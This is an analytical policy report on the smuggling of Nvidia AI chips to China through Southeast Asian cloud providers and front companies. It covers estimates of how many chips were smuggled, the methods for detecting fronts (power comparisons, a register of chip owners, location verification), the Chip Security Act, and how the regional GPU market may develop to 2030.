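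Whether this case counts as diversion through a cloud provider depends on Company-1's business. Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company with links to Thailand's national AI initiative, and said that Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any business with OBON or Supermicro. Epoch AI presents the case as evidence of diversion by cloud companies but describes the buyer only as a pass-through entity.

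None of these accounts mentions a customer who rented a GPU from Company-1, and prosecutors say it had no room for most of its servers. It may have had a small cloud business, or planned one as part of the Thai initiative. But the public evidence doesn't establish that it ran any cloud service, so it is safest to describe it as a bulk buyer that passed servers on.

Megaspeed and Company-1 also appear to be different companies with different suppliers. Supermicro denies that Megaspeed was ever its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed bought from Aivres and directly from Nvidia.

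### Aperia and the smaller cases

Singapore's best-known prosecution over Nvidia exports began with an anonymous tip, which led police to raid 22 locations in February 2025. Prosecutors charged two Singaporeans with conspiring to deceive a server supplier about who would use its machines, and a Chinese man with a similar fraud, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases includes Aperia, with about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, and the Chinese man's case, with 5,600 worth $140 million. These add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case, so Aperia is probably the company in the case against the two Singaporeans. Its full name, Aperia Cloud Services, suggests that it at least presented itself as a cloud provider.

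The charges, still unproven, concern false statements to suppliers. When the men were charged, Singapore's home affairs minister said the servers had gone to Malaysia but he didn't know whether they had stayed there. Epoch AI's list therefore includes about 15,600 GPUs whose final destination the authorities hadn't established.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found evidence of diversion on a much smaller scale. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of the chips in one eight-GPU H100 server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July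 2025 and January 2026.

These findings come from documents and aren't the subject of any court case. The counts are probably far below the true totals, as C4ADS argues, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. But some of the universities' chips may not have arrived, because *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, cites a tender that the university hadn't yet awarded. C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which doesn't show that its chips went there.

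Other cases don't involve cloud providers. A defendant's admissions in a plea deal over a company called Hao Global cover 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI treats as having reached China. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused a Californian of using his own computer company to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. That case is too recent to be in Epoch AI's list.

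| Case | Claim | Status | Was the buyer a cloud provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Some of 50,000 missing GPUs went to China | Alleged; the company denies it | Yes |
| Company-1 | It bought $2.5 billion of servers, and most went to China | Alleged | Not established |
| Company-1 | At least $510 million of servers went to China in spring 2025 | Alleged | Not established |
| Sun | He conspired to smuggle servers to China | Admitted | He was a broker |
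| Aperia | Its buyers lied about who would use $250 million of servers | Alleged | Apparently |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s reached China | Admitted | No |
| Californian company | It smuggled over $300 million of servers | Alleged | No |
| C4ADS shipments | 50 shipments reached Hong Kong or mainland China | Inferred from trade data | Not stated |

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power Epoch thinks China had. The smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad.

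Epoch AI reaches this figure by separately estimating how many chips left lawful supply chains and how many chips vendors sold inside China. It doesn't add the two estimates because every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so they should be roughly equal.

The diversion method starts with the listed cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing GPUs were diverted in the Megaspeed case, and between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers in the Company-1 case. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. Finally, it increases the result to account for undiscovered cases.

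Middle values give a rough version of the calculation. Company-1 contributes three-quarters of its 141,000 H100e, Megaspeed half of its 111,000, and the other cases all of their 30,000:

(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of diverted computing power. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's median for this method is 530,000 because its simulation draws thousands of combinations of values instead of using the middle of each range.

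The detection rate matters more than anything else in this calculation:

| Share of diversion that came to light | Total diverted to China (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for diverted chips. Epoch AI bases its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals past transactions. That is reasonable for a server maker that keeps sales records, but less so for a broker who deals in cash. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

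The resale method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells, as Grunewald and Fist did for 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI widens their range of vendors to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million of them through one reseller. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom reporters could find, and scales up its estimate to cover the rest.

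This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging simulated draws, giving more weight to the diversion result. The combined median is 660,000, which is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging pulls the median up.

### How it compares with other estimates

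Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated chip smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used their estimate to project smuggling in 2025. The figures below are the medians Epoch AI reports, in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 | 452,000, including CNAS's 2024 figure |
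| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the totals because the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents but only 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). The rest of the difference comes from the mix of chips each assumes was smuggled. Epoch AI thinks H100s and H200s made up about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, and that Blackwells made up about half in 2025.

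The three estimates agree within their very wide intervals, but that agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS, so an error in the number of vendors would affect all three. The diversion method is more independent, but it depends on an unmeasured detection rate.

SemiAnalysis's figure is equivalent to about 700,000 GPUs, well above Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. However, it dates from late 2026, so it may include another year of smuggling. Jefferies's upper figure of 240,000 is much lower, but within Epoch AI's interval.

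### The cloud route's share of the known cases

Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e are about 39% of the 282,000 in Epoch AI's list. Adding the 141,000 from the Supermicro case brings the share to about 89%. The share depends heavily on what counts as a cloud provider and which allegations are true.

| Cases that count as the cloud route | H100e | Share of listed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia only, if Megaspeed diverted nothing | 10,000 of 171,000 | 6% |
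| Megaspeed | 111,000 of 282,000 | 39% |
| Megaspeed and Aperia | 121,000 of 282,000 | 43% |
| Megaspeed and Company-1 | 252,000 of 282,000 | 89% |
| All three | 262,000 of 282,000 | 93% |

The 89% figure is better read as the share of two very large buyers. It supports the idea that bulk orders can supply smugglers on a large scale, which is close to what Grunewald and Aird feared. But it is much weaker evidence about cloud providers, because the larger buyer may not have been one.

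These shares also can't be applied to Epoch AI's figure of 660,000. The resale method counts chips on sale in China, where a buyer usually can't tell whether a server came from a cloud provider in Johor or a distributor in Dubai. If all the alleged diversion by Megaspeed and Company-1 took place, it would make up 38% of the 660,000, and the other 62% would have come by routes that nobody has described in detail.

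Large buyers are probably over-represented among known cases. A $2 billion customer attracts attention from Nvidia's managers, customs officers, lenders and journalists. More people also know about a large scheme, and prosecutors have more reason to spend years on it. A trader who sends 60 chips to Shenzhen may never appear in any record. Epoch AI's list does include a case of six chips, but only because the student who carried them talked to a reporter.

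Suppose investigators find half of the computing power diverted through very large buyers but only a tenth of the rest. The 252,000 H100e from Megaspeed and Company-1 would then imply a true total of 504,000 for very large buyers, and the 30,000 from the other cases would imply 300,000 for everyone else. Very large buyers' share of the total would fall from 89% to 63%, and total smuggling would be about 800,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's interval.

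Real cloud providers could be an exception, since a working data centre and paying tenants make them harder to expose. If so, detected cases would overstate the share of large buyers overall but understate the share of real cloud providers. The evidence is too limited to say which effect is stronger, since two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the list and a third case of similar size would change every percentage above.

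### What the 2023 forecast got right

If Megaspeed diverted all 50,000 missing GPUs, it sent somewhat under 20,000 a year to China, close to Grunewald and Aird's median estimate of 14,000 for all front companies in 2025. Company-1 bought roughly 80,000 GPUs over two years, which would add 40,000 a year if it was also a front. The combined rate would be about four times their median but well below the top of their interval, 210,000. If Megaspeed diverted nothing and Company-1 had no cloud business, the only sizeable case left in Epoch AI's list would be Aperia's, which is unproven.

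Grunewald and Aird were less accurate about front companies. They expected a front to buy about 8,000 GPUs a year, send most of them to China and stay out of the news. Megaspeed bought about 50,000 a year and was in the news by 2025. At worst, it diverted about 37% of what it bought and kept the rest in data centres, apparently for Chinese tenants. Their study left out such rentals, so they didn't consider that lawful Chinese demand could both fund a front's growth and explain its orders.

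They also thought there was about a 70% chance that BIS would suspect smuggling on this scale within a year. BIS did begin looking at Megaspeed in 2024, about a year after its founding, but took much longer to act. Nvidia stopped treating Megaspeed as an acceptable customer in June 2025. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary allegedly received chips until early 2026, and BIS didn't blacklist the two companies until November 2026.

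## Which checks can tell a working cloud provider from a front?

Megaspeed had data centres, tens of thousands of GPUs and paying customers, so it would have passed any simple test of whether it was a real cloud provider. But a front company can have all of these. The signs of a front are fewer GPUs on site than it bought, or too few customers for the size of its orders. A useful check therefore has to count the GPUs or customers and compare the total with a figure that didn't come from the provider.

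### Vetting before the sale

Nvidia or a server maker can ask who owns a buyer, who is lending it money, where the servers will go and who will rent them. Apart from BIS's licence decision, this is the only check that can stop a sale before the chips leave. It takes up the seller's staff time and delays the buyer. Grunewald and Fist argue that AI chip companies have less experience of exporting sensitive goods than defence companies do. Nvidia seems to accept that it needs more of this expertise. On 30 November 2026 it announced a new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. A new national security team will assess the risk of Nvidia's products, services and customers (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

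Vetting didn't keep Megaspeed from becoming Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS describes the company's ultimate owners as a web, which a salesperson with a company register and little time would struggle to untangle. Tenants are often easier to check than owners, because the seller can call a tenant and ask whether it has signed a contract. But a seller who vets a buyer only once will miss later changes, and C4ADS wants companies to treat compliance as an ongoing duty.

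Much of the burden falls on honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported additional safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### Visits after delivery

An inspector can count servers, compare their serial numbers with the sales record and see whether they are running. Nvidia makes such visits itself, and BIS sends export control officers. Visits have sometimes given false reassurance, since an inspector sees only one site on one day. But Nvidia's count of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites is among the strongest reasons to suspect Megaspeed, because Bloomberg had a separate import figure to compare it with.

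BIS has few people for this work, with only one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its $55 million enforcement budget for 2024 had to pay for much more than visits. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought that roughly $50 million more for BIS would substantially reduce the chance of large-scale smuggling. The White House's request for the 2026 fiscal year would have added $122 million for the whole agency, but it came before the November 2026 rule gave BIS thousands of potential licence applicants and tenants to consider.

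Video inspections are cheaper than physical visits, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they are easier to stage. They probably work best as a quick follow-up when other evidence has raised a question.

### Comparing GPUs with electricity

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would let officials compare how many GPUs a data centre has imported with how much electricity it uses. The Vanguard USA reports that when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the law on 12 November 2026, he said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them.

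In the earlier example, the provider declares 8,000 B300s but has only 1,600 (20%) on site. The table compares the electricity that the two numbers of GPUs would use at 2.1 kilowatts each. Real clusters have quiet hours, so the table assumes that an idle server draws 30% of its full power.

| GPUs switched on | How busy they are | Average power | Electricity in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Always | 16.8 MW | 12.1 GWh |
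| 8,000 | 70% of the time | 13.3 MW | 9.6 GWh |
| 8,000 | Never | 5.0 MW | 3.6 GWh |
| 1,600 | Always | 3.4 MW | 2.4 GWh |
| 1,600 | 70% of the time | 2.7 MW | 1.9 GWh |

On these assumptions, even 8,000 idle GPUs would use more electricity than 1,600 busy ones. The official would expect about 13 megawatts and see about 3.

A reading of 3 megawatts can still have an innocent explanation. The other 6,400 GPUs may be in a warehouse waiting for a power connection or network parts, in a second building with its own meter, or switched off because the provider lost its tenant. The provider can settle the matter by showing the machines to an inspector. Losing a tenant becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the GPUs sit idle, because renting out 6,400 of them at late November's B300 rental price could earn about $280 million a year at 70% use.

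Comparing a site's power use with its GPU count also requires knowing the GPU model. By Humain's planning figures, 8,000 B300s need about 18 megawatts and 8,000 Vera Rubin GPUs about 26. Johari hadn't said whether operators would have to declare models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. A rough ratio of power to GPUs is enough to pick out a site that uses a fifth of the power it should, even though, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says, it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of GPUs from electricity alone. In a shared colocation building, the ratio means little unless each customer has its own meter.

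Malaysia's plan is some way from working. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described it as a law under consideration. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators will have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls. In late November, Johari's ministry had no details of operators' customers in China.

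Johari's plan to bill operators for power they reserve but don't use would give honest operators a reason to reserve less, which would make any remaining gap between reserved and used power more informative. The charge wouldn't deter a front, because at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 13.4 unused megawatts would cost about $12 million a year, compared with about $400 million for the missing GPUs.

### A register of chip owners

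The register that Grunewald and Aird proposed would depend on sellers reporting every export of advanced chips to BIS. Officials could use it to pick chips at random for inspection and to see where large numbers were accumulating. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of every export, re-export and change of owner. The monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five countries are a small step in this direction, but they cover buyers whom BIS has exempted from licences, and a front is more likely to be among the buyers that still need them.

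In a Shanghai case, Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack listed in Chinese loan filings as collateral offered by a company that provides services to Megaspeed. Reporters looked up a serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the machine was a GB300 built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, according to Thomas (2026), in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. They couldn't establish how it got to China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A register would have given them the last declared owner, or at least the first buyer.

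Registers are cheap to run but contain only what companies report. When a chip is missing, a register shows which company to ask about it, but this helps only if somebody checks which chips are missing.

Companies also have reasons to dislike such checks. A list of who owns how many GPUs, and where, would interest competitors, and a list of tenants would be even more sensitive. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Jakarta Post, said that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators and that colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the machines. He wants companies to have a secure, confidential way to report.

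Governments also disagree about who should hold the records. Johari has said that US authorities can ask the Malaysian government if they need confirmation. This respects Malaysia's sovereignty, but it makes the check depend on his ministry's willingness to investigate. On 12 November he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's subsidiary, Speedmatrix, but less than two weeks later his ministry was checking the company with other agencies. If BIS or Nvidia held the records instead, Malaysians could reasonably ask why a foreign agency or company should know where the servers in their hospitals and banks are.

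### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Each advanced Nvidia chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its key to sign a reply that proves its identity. The server measures how long the exchange took. If *t* is that time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, then the distance *d* between them can't be more than

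d = c × t ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, because no signal travels faster than light. Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take more than 25, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and cables don't run straight.

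A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A thirty-millisecond delay might mean the chip is in Shenzhen or that the line in Penang is congested, so the server has to repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Officials can also combine distances from several servers to narrow down the chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision of this method as relatively low. That hardly matters for Malaysia, where the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Northern Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements from each server to calculate the most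 likely area, which could help near borders.

The method needs no new hardware. A rudimentary version already works on H100s, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of two of the B300 servers in the earlier example. The estimate excludes the cost of following up on chips that fail the test.

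A chip has to be running and connected to answer a location check, so the check reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A front would probably divert its GPUs before switching them on. A missing reply is evidence only if someone knows which chips should have replied by now, which is a strong reason to combine location checks with a register, as IAPS recommends. A location check also can't show who is renting a chip, so a GPU in Johor that serves a company in Shenzhen would pass.

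### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That December it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for customers to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

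Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but it became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States so that they can prove the identity and location of their GPUs in BIS audits.

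The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia may have some leverage, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Indosat, as a telecoms operator, might not count as a neocloud.

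The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The law might not require signal checks, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted regular audits at the buyer's site and certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signal checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

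By 11 November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

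Opponents of the Chip Security Act object mainly on security grounds. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access that hardly anyone adopted. It also argues that location checks are unreliable and untested at scale. The second argument is stronger, because a prototype on a few H100s is weak evidence of how the checks would work on a million chips on poor networks. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out any requirement for kill switches or geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a set area).

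A signed reply to a message doesn't let anyone switch a chip off, so the comparison with Clipper seems overstated for the Act as drafted. It would better fit Foster's next proposal, which would require each advanced chip to verify that it has an operating licence before it could connect.

### What happens with ten times as many buyers?

Suppose the number of bulk buyers in Southeast Asia grows from 20 to 200, each with 8,000 GPUs. If officials want to visit each buyer twice a year, read its meter monthly and ask every chip for its location, the workload grows as follows:

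| Check | 20 buyers | 200 buyers | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting, once a year | 20 reviews | 200 reviews | Trained staff at Nvidia and server makers |
| Visits | 40 a year | 400 a year | Inspectors |
| Power comparison | 240 readings a year | 2,400 readings a year | Mostly software |
| Register | 160,000 chips | 1.6 million chips | Mostly software |
| Location | 160,000 chips | 1.6 million chips | Software, then staff for chips that don't answer |

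Visits are the hardest check to scale up. Making 400 a year for a single kind of product in one region would equal 40% of the roughly 1,000 checks BIS made worldwide in 2021. The work of vetting grows just as fast, but Nvidia can pay for it from the extra sales, whereas BIS has to ask Congress for money to make more visits.

Software handles the other three checks until something looks wrong. If ordinary faults keep 0.5% of chips from responding in a given month, the number to follow up grows from 800 to 8,000. These faults should be scattered across owners, but a front would have thousands of unresponsive chips registered to one owner. Officials could ignore most of the scattered cases and send inspectors to the few owners with many unresponsive chips. IAPS recommends a similar order, with signal checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks odd.

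Tips from insiders also become more likely as the market grows, because more people work in data centres. Singapore's server fraud case began with such a tip. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward insiders' tips, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud.

None of this automation identifies the people who rent the chips. To find Chinese tenants, officials still depend on providers' customer records, which someone has to read. A provider with 8,000 GPUs might have one tenant or several hundred, and each tenant might have clients of its own, so the work of reading records could grow faster than the number of providers buying chips.

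## How may the regional markets develop to 2030?

Southeast Asia's GPU market after 2026 depends mostly on how BIS handles licences, and four developments seem plausible. BIS could steadily license vetted local providers, American companies could build most of the capacity themselves, orders could move to countries where buyers need no licence, or providers could turn to Chinese chips. These could happen together, so Microsoft might build more data centres in Malaysia in the same year that a local operator there buys from Huawei.

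### What the forecasts assume

Tan cites a projection that the Southeast Asian data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030. Yicai Global reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the region's computing-centre services would pass $10 billion that year. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, since estimates of a data-centre market often include ordinary storage and office software. If they did, the market would triple in four years, growing by about 32% a year.

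Both forecasts also predate the November 2026 rule, which threatens the long Chinese contracts that Tan expected to fill much of the new capacity. An industry insider told Yicai Global that without China the region couldn't use all the computing power it was building.

By a rough calculation, Chinese tenants may account for about a third of the $10 billion market. The Megaspeed, Aolani and Indosat rentals come to about 124,000 GPUs, which would bring in $3.5 billion a year at the hourly price of $3.19 per GPU used earlier for a customer who reserves every hour. The true share could be lower, because Aolani may not have installed all its GPUs, or higher, because reporters have surely missed other rentals. If Chinese tenants also made up a third of the 2030 market and all of them left, about $20 billion would remain. If they made up half, $15 billion would remain. Either way the market would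 still grow, but more slowly.

Analysts have begun to lower their expectations for the next year. Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects AI investment to slow into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. But Lim still expects business cloud services, domestic digitalisation and sovereign AI (computing that a government wants under its own control) to sustain wider data-centre investment.

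Most analysts quoted there think Malaysia has the most to lose, but Thailand may be almost as exposed. According to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*, Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion of data-centre investment by February 2026, less than the $24.8 billion that ByteDance alone plans to spend in the country.

Electricity is unlikely to be the main limit on GPU purchases in Malaysia. The country's 12.3-gigawatt data-centre pipeline could run almost 6 million GPUs at 2.1 kilowatts each, far more than anyone has proposed to buy. Singapore's total data-centre capacity is an estimated 1.6 gigawatts, so its market will stay small whatever BIS decides.

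### Steady licences for vetted local providers

BIS could approve a few non-American buyers, which would give lenders precedents. Approvals might progress as they did in the UAE, where BIS licensed G42 individually in November 2025 and, eight months later, let approved UAE companies buy without a licence.

Singapore looks like the best candidate for similar treatment. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help US officials check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

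Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 statistics that Head Topics cites. Wong said his government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy them. If the 1% is a share of Nvidia's total sales, it comes to about $2.2 billion a year, or about 35,000 GPUs at $62,500 each, which is few enough for a government to track. They would need around 73 megawatts, under 5% of Singapore's data-centre capacity. The 35,000 is also a rough ceiling on recent local demand, since it includes any GPUs that American cloud companies installed in Singapore.

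The other three countries have less developed export controls, which BIS considers when it reviews an application. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre, says that Malaysia has export control laws, Thailand hasn't fully implemented its framework, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. An Indonesian telecoms operator could therefore wait longer than a Singapore start-up with a weaker record.

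In early December it was still largely unclear how fast BIS would move. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expected new projects to be delayed by months and told CNA that "the financing waits" when a borrower can't give a delivery date. A person familiar with Nvidia's shipment halt said a mechanism exists for releasing the delayed servers but gave no timeline, according to Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

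Local providers that don't need Chinese tenants would benefit, as would the telecoms operators, research institutes and sovereign AI projects that Hendrichs says want to own their chips. Diversion would become harder than in 2025, unless approvals became a formality. Chinese companies could still rent small amounts of computing power, but they would lose access to large clusters unless BIS licensed those too.

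### American companies build most of the capacity

Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes how the exemption for American companies creates a two-tier market, in which local rivals wait for BIS approval. Customers who need a firm delivery date will tend to choose the American provider, even if both providers eventually get their chips.

The evidence so far is strongest for this development, because much of the building had started before the rule. American cloud companies had committed more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Zenlayer had taken over the space that Bridge Data Centres once reserved for Megaspeed.

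American AI companies also want to rent in the region. Besides its contract with OpenAI, Firmus has agreed to rent Nvidia-powered computing to Meta from sites across Southeast Asia, Indian Defense News reports. But Firmus is Australian, so it probably needs licences for the GPUs even though its customers are American. If it can't get the licences in time, Meta and OpenAI could turn to an American provider in the same country or build somewhere else.

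Amazon, Google and Microsoft would gain most, along with the landlords and power companies that serve them. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's colocation market will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over five to seven years. That forecast could prove right even if the tenants are American, since a landlord earns the same rent whoever owns the GPUs. Local companies could still use AI through American clouds, but few would own much hardware.

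Diversion would probably fall, because the biggest cloud companies run their own GPUs and would put a huge business at risk by selling a few thousand to smugglers. But a small American neocloud with a new Malaysian subsidiary may deserve as much suspicion as a local one, as the smuggling charges against the Californian suggest.

Chinese companies would be able to rent no more from these providers in Malaysia than from anyone else, but BIS has few tools to restrict who rents chips in data centres inside the United States. Tan explains that this is because a sale to a company operating there isn't an export. The rule could therefore move some Chinese training runs from Johor to Virginia, since Tan expects controls that apply only abroad to push Chinese tenants towards American sites.

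### Orders move to countries where buyers need no licence

A provider with non-Chinese tenants can put its GPUs almost anywhere with cheap power and a good network. If BIS takes a year to process a Malaysian application, the same order could go to Japan, India or Norway in the meantime. Some of the region's providers already have sites elsewhere. Firmus runs a data centre in Australia, and Bitdeer is building in Norway.

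Southeast Asia has few alternative locations. Laos and Myanmar are on the BIS lists that have required licences since 2023, which leaves the Philippines as the largest obvious alternative. It would need power and data centres on a scale that took Malaysia several years to build. Countries that already have the data centres, chiefly Japan, South Korea and India, are therefore likely to gain more.

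Moving to another country would do little to help a provider that depends on Chinese tenants, because the 12 million TPP threshold applies worldwide. Chinese companies would only gain more places to spread small rentals.

BIS can also add countries quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS announced it. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the government might look at other markets later. He called Brazil "the outlier" among the five and guessed that BIS was worried about the country's growing computing capacity and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company. Many other countries fit that description, and a lender financing a five-year project in one of them would have to allow for the possibility that it will need a licence partway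 through.

This is the worst of the four developments for diversion. New buyers would order from places where sellers have little experience and BIS does not review buyers individually, roughly as in Malaysia before the rule. Front companies would have more reason to move than honest providers, which can apply for a licence and expect a fair chance of getting one.

### Providers turn to Chinese chips

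Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects operators in the region to look for customers outside China or adopt other chips, including Chinese ones, which he says still need time to mature. Huawei is the obvious supplier. Its Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's GPUs, and it has started to sell them abroad:

- In South Korea, Huawei has begun selling the Ascend 950PR and 950DT and a complete system called Atlas 950 through local partners, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), a Russian summary of a DigiTimes report.
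- Overseas customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).
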